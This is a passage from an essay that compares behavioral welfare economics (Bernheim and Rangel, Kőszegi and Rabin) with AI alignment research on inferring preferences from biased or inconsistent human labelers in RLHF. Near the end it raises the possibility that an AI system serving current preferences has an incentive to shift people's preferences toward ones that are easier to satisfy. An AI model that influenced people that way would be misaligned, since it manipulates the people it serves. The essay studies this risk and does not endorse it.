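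Letting the person choose which of the two choices should count does not by itself break the tie. They would have to make this choice before the snack is at hand, and so from the same distance as when choosing a day ahead, which is the perspective in dispute. This choice would also be one more choice situation, and adding it to the domain cannot give P* any new rankings. It therefore settles the matter only if the analyst has already decided that it outranks the other choices. Defending the analyst's decision by appeal to yet another choice leads to an infinite regress.

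### When choices are random

P* depends on whether a person ever chooses an option, not on how often. Under the Boltzmann model, every option on a menu has some chance of being chosen, so with enough data the person will have chosen everything from every menu, and P*, read literally, will rank nothing. A large utility gap does little to prevent this. With a gap of 3 at β = 1, the person picks the better of two options 95% of the time, but the chance of doing so 100 times in a row is below 1%. More data make the logit's estimates more precise but can only remove rankings from P*.

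One response is to treat the randomness as error. *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke, 2018) gives axioms under which an analyst can infer from a person's random choices both their true preference and their tendency to make mistakes. The logit model is the special case in which the paper's measure of error-proneness is constant.

*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) requires less structure. For each candidate ranking, its method goes through the observed choices and counts the available options ranked above the chosen one. The ranking with the lowest total is taken as the welfare ranking. The paper proves that this method recovers the true ranking in a broad class of models in which people choose better options more often. In the snack example, ranking fruit first conflicts with 110 choices and ranking chocolate first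 conflicts with 90, so the method ranks chocolate first. With 300 choices made a day ahead and 100 on the spot, those totals would be 170 and 230, and the method would rank fruit first. The method can handle noise, but like the pooled logit it does not address frames.

An analyst can combine the two approaches by fitting a separate logit for each frame and ranking x above y only if x has the higher utility in every frame. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* is equivalent to this rule when choices within each frame follow a consistent ranking and every menu can occur in every frame. Fruit and chocolate would still be unranked, but if the utility of stale crackers were 2 below that of chocolate in both frames, fruit and chocolate would both rank above them. Only the sign of each utility difference matters, so the analyst does not need to know β. However, the analyst must assume that the noise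 within a frame is error rather than changing taste.

Data can show how often such cautious criteria leave the analyst without an answer. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2017) took standard laboratory and field datasets and applied two criteria that assume no model of the decision process. They found that the criteria usually left little ambiguity about what to select from each menu.

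### Whether welfare analysis needs a model of the chooser

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, object that choices alone can never reveal welfare, because people may care about which options they have as well as which one they choose. In their extreme example, a person always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were unavoidable. No choice could refute this, since offering a choice makes death avoidable. Common sense rules this out, but other cases are less clear. Someone who always shares when given the chance may enjoy sharing, or may share out of guilt and wish the chance had never come up.

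Since assumptions are unavoidable, Kőszegi and Rabin propose making reasonable ones that let an observer infer preferences and mistakes together. Suppose that after three heads in a row, a person prefers a bet paying $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one paying $120 on heads and $90 on tails. After three tails the pattern reverses, and before any flips the person takes whichever bet has the higher total payoff. If money is worth the same to them however the coin lands, they must believe that a run of heads makes tails more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

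This mistake then helps reveal other preferences. Suppose that after three heads, the same person would rather have four apples on heads and four oranges on tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. They are giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which they wrongly think is more likely, so they must like oranges better.

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) extend the method to people's beliefs about their own behavior. An analyst could offer the snack chooser a small payment for correctly predicting the next day's choice. Someone who keeps predicting fruit and then taking chocolate has misjudged their future behavior. Whether taking the chocolate is also a mistake depends on the theory the analyst uses to explain the wrong predictions.

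In a 2016 article revising the framework, Bernheim agrees that every approach needs assumptions about what people care about, but wants to avoid unnecessary ones about how they decide. With the coin bets, for example, the experimenter could give the two sides new names before each flip, without revealing which is which, so that the person cannot tell which side is "due." If past flips then no longer affect the bets, the analyst can use the new bets and drop the originals. The analyst would still have to ask questions about probability to confirm that the person misunderstood the original bets, but would not need a full model of the misunderstanding.

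Limited attention poses a harder problem, because P* can give the wrong answer even when it seems unambiguous. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) describes a shopper who ranks four products t, x, z, y from best to worst, but visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which holds two products. The store always puts y and z there when it has them, cannot fit x beside y, and adds t only if there is still space. The shopper therefore never sees or buys x when y is in stock, and buys y when only x and y are in stock. As a result, P* ranks y above x, the opposite of the shopper's preference.

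Their model recovers the right order from the same choices. It assumes that removing an unnoticed product does not change which products the shopper notices. With all four in stock, the shopper buys z. When y sells out, the shopper buys x instead, so they must have noticed y when they bought z, and preferred z to it. When z sells out as well, the shopper buys t, so they had noticed z when they bought x, and preferred x to it. So x ranks above z, and z above y.

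Bernheim and Rangel's rule about misperception would exclude the cases in which the shopper overlooked x. That would leave no informative choices between x and y, so the analyst would have to put the two side by side and see which one the shopper picks. The analyst would also need to know that the shopper skips the second aisle. A model can replace such evidence if its assumption about attention is correct. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, also favor basing welfare analysis on a model of how people choose, though they acknowledge that this has its own problems.

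One such problem is that very different models can fit the same choices. In *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, Patel (2025) studies shoppers who share the same preferences but ignore a product if its price exceeds a personal limit. With one product and the option of not buying, this model can reproduce any choices from a standard class of random utility models, but it implies larger losses from a price rise. Suppose the price rises from $10 to $12 and some people stop buying. In the random utility model, the product was worth at most $12 to them, so each loses at most $2. In the attention model, it may be worth $20 to everyone, and those who stop noticing it lose $10 each.

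This supports the critics' claim that welfare depends on how people decide. It also supports Bernheim's complaint that economists often lack the evidence to choose between models, and that even those who agree on a model can disagree about which part of it represents welfare.

### Whether there is a preference to recover

A more radical objection is that people may have no consistent preferences beneath their mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that much of behavioral welfare economics treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices, and tries to work out what the inner agent wants. But Infante and his coauthors see no reason to think that removing errors of reasoning would make a person's preferences the same in every context. For example, someone who reasons without error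 may still want chocolate more when it is on the table.

Thoma (2021) considers this critique powerful and argues that the criticized approaches need different normative foundations to be even minimally plausible. Bernheim and Rangel had already offered one alternative, in which choices guide welfare judgments because they are the person's choices, whether or not they reflect an underlying preference.

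Bernheim went further in 2016 by rejecting the idea of "true preferences" that exist before a person has to choose. People have many separate feelings and concerns, and combine them only when a decision or a question requires it. How they weigh each one may depend on the context, so two conflicting choices can both be sound. Bernheim still defers to people's choices rather than their reports of happiness, because a person making a choice has the same aim as a planner, to select the option that is best for that person.

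This change required a new definition of a mistake, since a mistake can no longer be defined as a departure from true preferences. Bernheim considers a choice mistaken if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences in a way that conflicts with information they had, and would choose another available option without the misunderstanding. Regret alone is not enough, because the person may only be weighing things differently now.

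The 2016 article also gives P* a stronger justification. Bernheim requires a welfare criterion to have no cycles, to rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, and never to contradict a choice in the welfare-relevant domain. Only P* satisfies all three conditions. It often gives a range of values. If someone's price for an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on the frame, and no frame is suspect, owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

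Such ranges can be narrow enough to guide policy. Bernheim and two colleagues studied default contributions to American 401(k) retirement plans, which many workers never change. Workers behave as if opting out were very costly, and analysts disagree about whether that cost is real. But the cost only matters for workers who opt out, and they tend to be the ones for whom it is low. Counting the cost in full or heavily discounting it therefore made little difference to the results.

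The disagreement remains for the snacks, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev trace it to a conflict between two principles: that what is good for a person should not depend on the context of choice, and that the person is always the best judge. Both principles can hold when choices are consistent. Here, the first requires one ranking of the snacks for both occasions, which means overruling some of the person's choices. Under the second, fruit is better when the person chooses a day ahead, and chocolate is better when they choose on the spot.

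People regard some of their own inconsistencies as mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked subjects which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When their choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, many subjects revised the choices to fit it. This is some evidence that not every inconsistency reflects a legitimate change of perspective, though the study concerned lotteries rather than temptation.

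### Sales taxes at the supermarket

The best-known application of these ideas tests whether shoppers take sales tax into account. American stores usually post prices without the tax and add it at the register. For three weeks, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, added tags to about 750 products in a California grocery store, showing the price including the 7.375% sales tax. Sales of the tagged products fell by about 8% compared with other products and other stores, although the tags didn't change what shoppers paid. The researchers estimated that shoppers responded to tax added at the register only about 35% as strongly as to an equal increase in the posted price.

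"Salience and Taxation" measures welfare by assuming that shoppers choose correctly when the tag includes the tax. Suppose a shopper is willing to pay $10.50 for shampoo that costs $10 before tax and $10.74 after it. She buys it when the tag reads $10, but not when it reads $10.74. Under the paper's assumption, buying it is a mistake that costs her 24 cents. If both choices belong in the welfare-relevant domain, the unambiguous choice relation P* ranks neither option above the other.

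Bernheim considers this approach legitimate but thinks the researchers did not prove that the choices made with ordinary tags were mistaken. The researchers' own survey found that shoppers generally knew which products were taxed. The new tags might have changed how shoppers felt about the purchase, for instance by reminding them that some of the money would go to the government. To exclude the ordinary choices, the researchers would need evidence that shoppers failed to think of the tax at the shelf.

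A study of financial education by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi gives an example of such evidence. An investment of $10 that earns 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, pays about $24. If someone will pay less for it than for a simple promise of $24 in 15 days, the description is affecting the choice. If the person also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has grounds to exclude the choices about the investment and keep those about the simple promise. The difference between the two prices is then the most that the misunderstanding can cost the person in a single purchase. Teaching people about compound interest improved their test results and raised the prices they would pay, but it did not increase their welfare overall. Prices rose because of the course's motivational message rather than its explanations, so people offered more whether or not their original prices had been too low.

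## Inferring the preferences of biased people in AI alignment

A developer who trains an AI system on people's choices faces the same problem as the economists. Some of the choices are mistakes that tend to favor particular options, but the standard training loss treats choices that don't fit the learned preferences as random noise. AI researchers have tried modeling the bias, discarding suspect data and changing how they ask people to choose, and some have also argued that preferences are the wrong goal.

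### Modeling the bias

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built false beliefs and temptation into the choice rule. Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. One of them, Alice, passes up the nearest donut shop and heads for a vegetarian cafe, but stops at a second donut shop on the way.

A Boltzmann model can explain this walk only as noise. Evans and his coauthors explain it by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 6 and the cafe meal is worth 12. The nearest donut shop is 3 steps from Alice's starting point and the cafe is 6. At the start, the meal counts for more (12/7 = 1.71) than the donut (6/4 = 1.5), so she sets out for the cafe. At the door of the second donut shop,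 the donut counts for 6 and the meal, now 2 steps away, for only 4, so she goes in. An observer who knew k and the donut's value could infer from this walk that the meal is worth between 10.5 and 18. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearest donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second.

Alice fails to foresee her own weakness. Beth, who has similar tastes but foresees hers, takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the second donut shop. The inference program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each given the walk. Several explanations can remain plausible. For example, Beth may instead have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop on her route was closed.

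In one test, a person chose donuts on two walks and the cafe on one. The program put the probability that this person preferred the cafe at 59%. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% also thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split, but it suggests that many people do more than count choices. A version of the program that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

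This is close to Kőszegi and Rabin's proposal to infer preferences and mistakes together. Evans and colleagues cite Rabin's earlier work with Ted O'Donoghue on time inconsistency, but not his work with Kőszegi. In the dispute over the snacks, they measure preferences with undiscounted utilities, which means trusting the judgment Alice makes at a distance over the one she makes at the shop door. Their evidence is that human judges make similar inferences, and they call finding a better standard a priority for future work.

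### What behavior leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an AI system could work out people's biases and preferences from behavior alone. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into behavior. Suppose a woman always takes chocolate rather than fruit. At least four accounts fit:

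- She prefers chocolate and chooses well.
- She prefers fruit and always chooses what she likes least.
- She has no preference and takes chocolate out of habit.
- She thinks fruit is better for her but gives in to temptation.

Watching her for longer may not help, because these accounts can fit everything she would ever do equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward. They also apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show how badly an AI system can do when it doesn't know which reward is hers. Whatever the system does, its result under some reward falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

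Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward-planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that this does not pick out the right pair:

1. Applying the planner to the reward produces the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself.
2. A little extra code turns a description of the behavior into a pair. For example, the reward can be 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This pair says nothing useful about the person, but it is about as simple as a pair can be.
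3. A sensible account needs more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine. It is therefore probably longer.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner's aim leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. The correct account therefore has a counterpart, about equally simple, in which the person wants the opposite.

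The third step is a conjecture, but the others hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth step is a serious problem even if the third is false, because an AI system that cannot distinguish a person's goal from its opposite cannot safely pursue that goal.

Kőszegi and Rabin argued earlier that choices alone cannot reveal welfare. Their argument concerns what people care about, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann focus on how people decide and add that favoring simpler explanations does not help. All four conclude that the observer must add assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call theirs "normative assumptions" and infer that people must share some, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. They cite Paul Samuelson's 1948 work on revealed preference, but not Kőszegi and Rabin.

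One response is to learn the planner from data, starting with a Boltzmann planner and adjusting it to fit systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that this method still needs a constraint on which errors people make. They suggest resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Acting from habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. The assumption makes it implausible that someone always seeks the worst outcome, and it gives more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer.

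Zhi-Xuan and her coauthors say only that this may avoid the problem. Behavior alone cannot establish that people are resource-rational, so anyone who assumes it is accepting Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. They had considered a version of this assumption in which biases were efficient in the environment where humans evolved. They thought it extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it equates people's goals with evolution's.

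### Screening the data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether labelers' answers express preferences at all. They draw on survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question twice, months apart.

The researchers studied two datasets with scores out of 100. In PRISM, people rated AI responses, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as conflicting if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 19.9% of the pairs conflicted, compared with 35.7% in PluriHarms.

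The PluriHarms figure should be interpreted cautiously because it comes from 100 people's ratings of only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt really was more harmful. In the other three pairs, whose prompts meant the same thing, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

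Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave conflicting scores to exactly the same exchange. They attributed 25 to the absence of any preference. In one of these, a user wrote "Hello," the AI offered to help, and the user scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, they judged that the person had constructed a preference on the spot. For example, someone gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

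These categories depend on the researchers' own judgment of the content. The researchers report that conflicting scores for generic content always reflected a missing preference, but this is largely true by definition, because they treat such content as giving people nothing to prefer.

The inconsistency also affected the overall results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labelers rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the highly inconsistent labelers reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The limits of the scale may explain part of the gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, developers cannot rely on the inconsistencies to average out. Ghafouri and her colleagues leave open whether removing these labelers produces a better reward model.

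Some researchers would handle the problem with a richer noise model, such as a Bradley-Terry rule with separate parameters for each labeler. Ghafouri and her colleagues accept that such models exist and that training on a weak preference can be reasonable if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. But they argue that a random utility model cannot separate weak preferences from answers with no preference behind them, or from answers that depend on wording. These cases call for different remedies, such as discarding the answer or rewriting the question. They add that a standard noise model is poorly suited to inconsistency that correlates with lower harm ratings.

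That last point applies most strongly to models that vary only β, which can give an erratic labeler less weight but cannot correct for a tendency to rate harm too low. A model could adjust separately for each labeler's leniency, but this would still require some basis for deciding whether the lenient or the strict labelers were right.

Screening labelers resembles narrowing the welfare-relevant domain, but Bernheim and Rangel's test is stricter because it requires evidence of misperception, not just inconsistency. One of the PRISM cases probably meets this standard: a labeler gave 47 to a reply that merely repeated the user's prompt, apparently without reading it. The two scores for the answer about West do not clearly meet it, since both views of the answer are reasonable. Ghafouri and her colleagues also point out that a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass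 every consistency check while answering a different question from other labelers. They do not cite Bernheim and Rangel, Luce, or McFadden.

### Asking differently

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the model the algorithm assumes. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a delivery game. The vehicle lost a point for each move on an ordinary road and gained a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

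Suppose one clip shows three moves away from the destination that collect a coin, and another shows three moves toward the destination. The first clip has a total reward of −2 and the second −3. Under the partial-return model, the usual one in RLHF, people tend to prefer the first clip because its total reward is higher. Under the regret model, they tend to prefer the second because it shows better decisions. If the algorithm assumes one model and people follow the other, it can learn the wrong reward.

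The researchers tried three ways of steering people toward one model or the other. Showing people each clip's total or its regret moved their choices toward the model that matched the figure shown, in groups of about 40. Training people to calculate either figure also worked, in groups of 10. But when trained participants moved to a different game, only those who had learned partial return still differed significantly from untrained people. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired those who had learned regret.

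Changing the question, tested in groups of nine people, had weaker effects. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly toward partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. The researchers had excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited for this experiment because they failed checks of comprehension or attention. In a version of the game with random events, a question intended to steer people toward a third model significantly moved them toward regret instead. Training people in partial return made their choices fit that model, but the rewards learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly.

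Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express preferences, not the underlying reward. That claim is easier to defend in an experiment where researchers teach participants the reward in advance. Someone judging a sensitive answer from a chatbot may have no settled view until asked, so a question about "decision-making" may help form the preference it is supposed to measure.

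Economists also change the choice situation, but Bernheim proposed renaming the sides of the coin to remove a misunderstanding, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change the question to suit an algorithm. Their approach is most persuasive when the original question is vague and the new one makes clear what the developer wants to know. They do not cite Luce, McFadden, Bernheim and Rangel, or Kőszegi and Rabin.

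Labelers' answers can also depend on what they expect the AI system to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if a labeler recommends it to an imperfect driver, the car may go over the cliff.

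They tested this in simulations where an agent on a grid, standing in for the car, sometimes moved at random. When half of its moves were random, training on labels based on the belief that it had perfect control gave an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels based on the correct error rate. But when 10% of its moves were random, labels based on the belief in perfect control gave a higher return, 3.11 compared with 1.47.

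In a separate study, people watched a self-driving car either drive well or crash, then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. Those who saw the crash chose caution more often (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from people who watched no video beforehand. The analysis covered 46 people per group and used only answers given with extreme confidence.

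Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labelers how the system currently behaves. To distinguish this from manipulation, they say the demonstrations should be representative and not hide failures. This fits Bernheim and Rangel's concern with misperception. But the experiment used one flawless drive and one crash, so it shows that videos can change people's answers, not that representative videos improve them. A video of a crash may also frighten people more than it informs them, much as the financial course motivated people more than it informed them. Dandekar and colleagues cite Kőszegi and Rabin on systematic mistakes, and use Luce's axiom to extend their mathematical results to noisy labelers.

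### Replacing preferences as the standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the goal the other approaches share. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those values but should not be the target of alignment. They think an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

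One of their arguments is that labelers who say which response follows an instruction better are judging its quality as a response, not whether it would make anyone's life better. Someone can rate a persuasive advertisement highly without wanting to see it. This weakens the analogy with welfare economics, where the person choosing is usually the one whose welfare is in question. A labeler often judges answers meant for somebody else.

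Zhi-Xuan and her coauthors think a single numerical reward can still work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. It is less suitable for a choice between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom. A person may be unable to rank these options and yet not consider them equal. They suggest representing such cases with ranges of utility or with several separate values, which resembles Bernheim and Rangel's willingness to leave options unranked.

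Zhi-Xuan and her coauthors' view that people construct preferences also resembles Bernheim's 2016 account. But Bernheim still defers to choices that involve no misunderstanding, while they defer to agreed standards. In that respect they are closer to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, who doubted that removing errors would uncover consistent preferences. Zhi-Xuan and her coauthors still see a use, though, for estimating what someone would want after learning and thinking more, the kind of exercise those critics distrust.

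Such estimates are not enough when a person's values really change. If the AI system serves the person's current preferences, it may have an incentive to shift them toward something easier to satisfy. If it combines the preferences of past, present and future selves, it has to decide how much weight to give each one. The dispute over the snacks raises the same problem, but here the system can also influence the later preferences. Micah Carroll, one of Zhi-Xuan's coauthors, also worked on this problem with other colleagues in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Zhi-Xuan et al. cite that paper to support the point that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values.

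Role-based standards can forbid some kinds of influence without settling what is best for the person. For example, an assistant could have a duty not to encourage dependence, even if its users would later welcome the dependence. But these standards have to be negotiated, and people can misunderstand a proposed standard or accept a different one when the wording changes. Their agreement is therefore open to the same doubts as their other choices.

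### What the AI papers cite

None of the six AI papers discussed here cites Bernheim and Rangel, and they refer to the older work only here and there. Zhi-Xuan and her coauthors, for example, cite Luce when they explain the Boltzmann model and mention random utility models as a tool of marketing research. But all six papers cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. AI researchers seem to have learned from psychology that people's choices are biased, then worked out what to do about it with little reference to the economists who had faced the same question.
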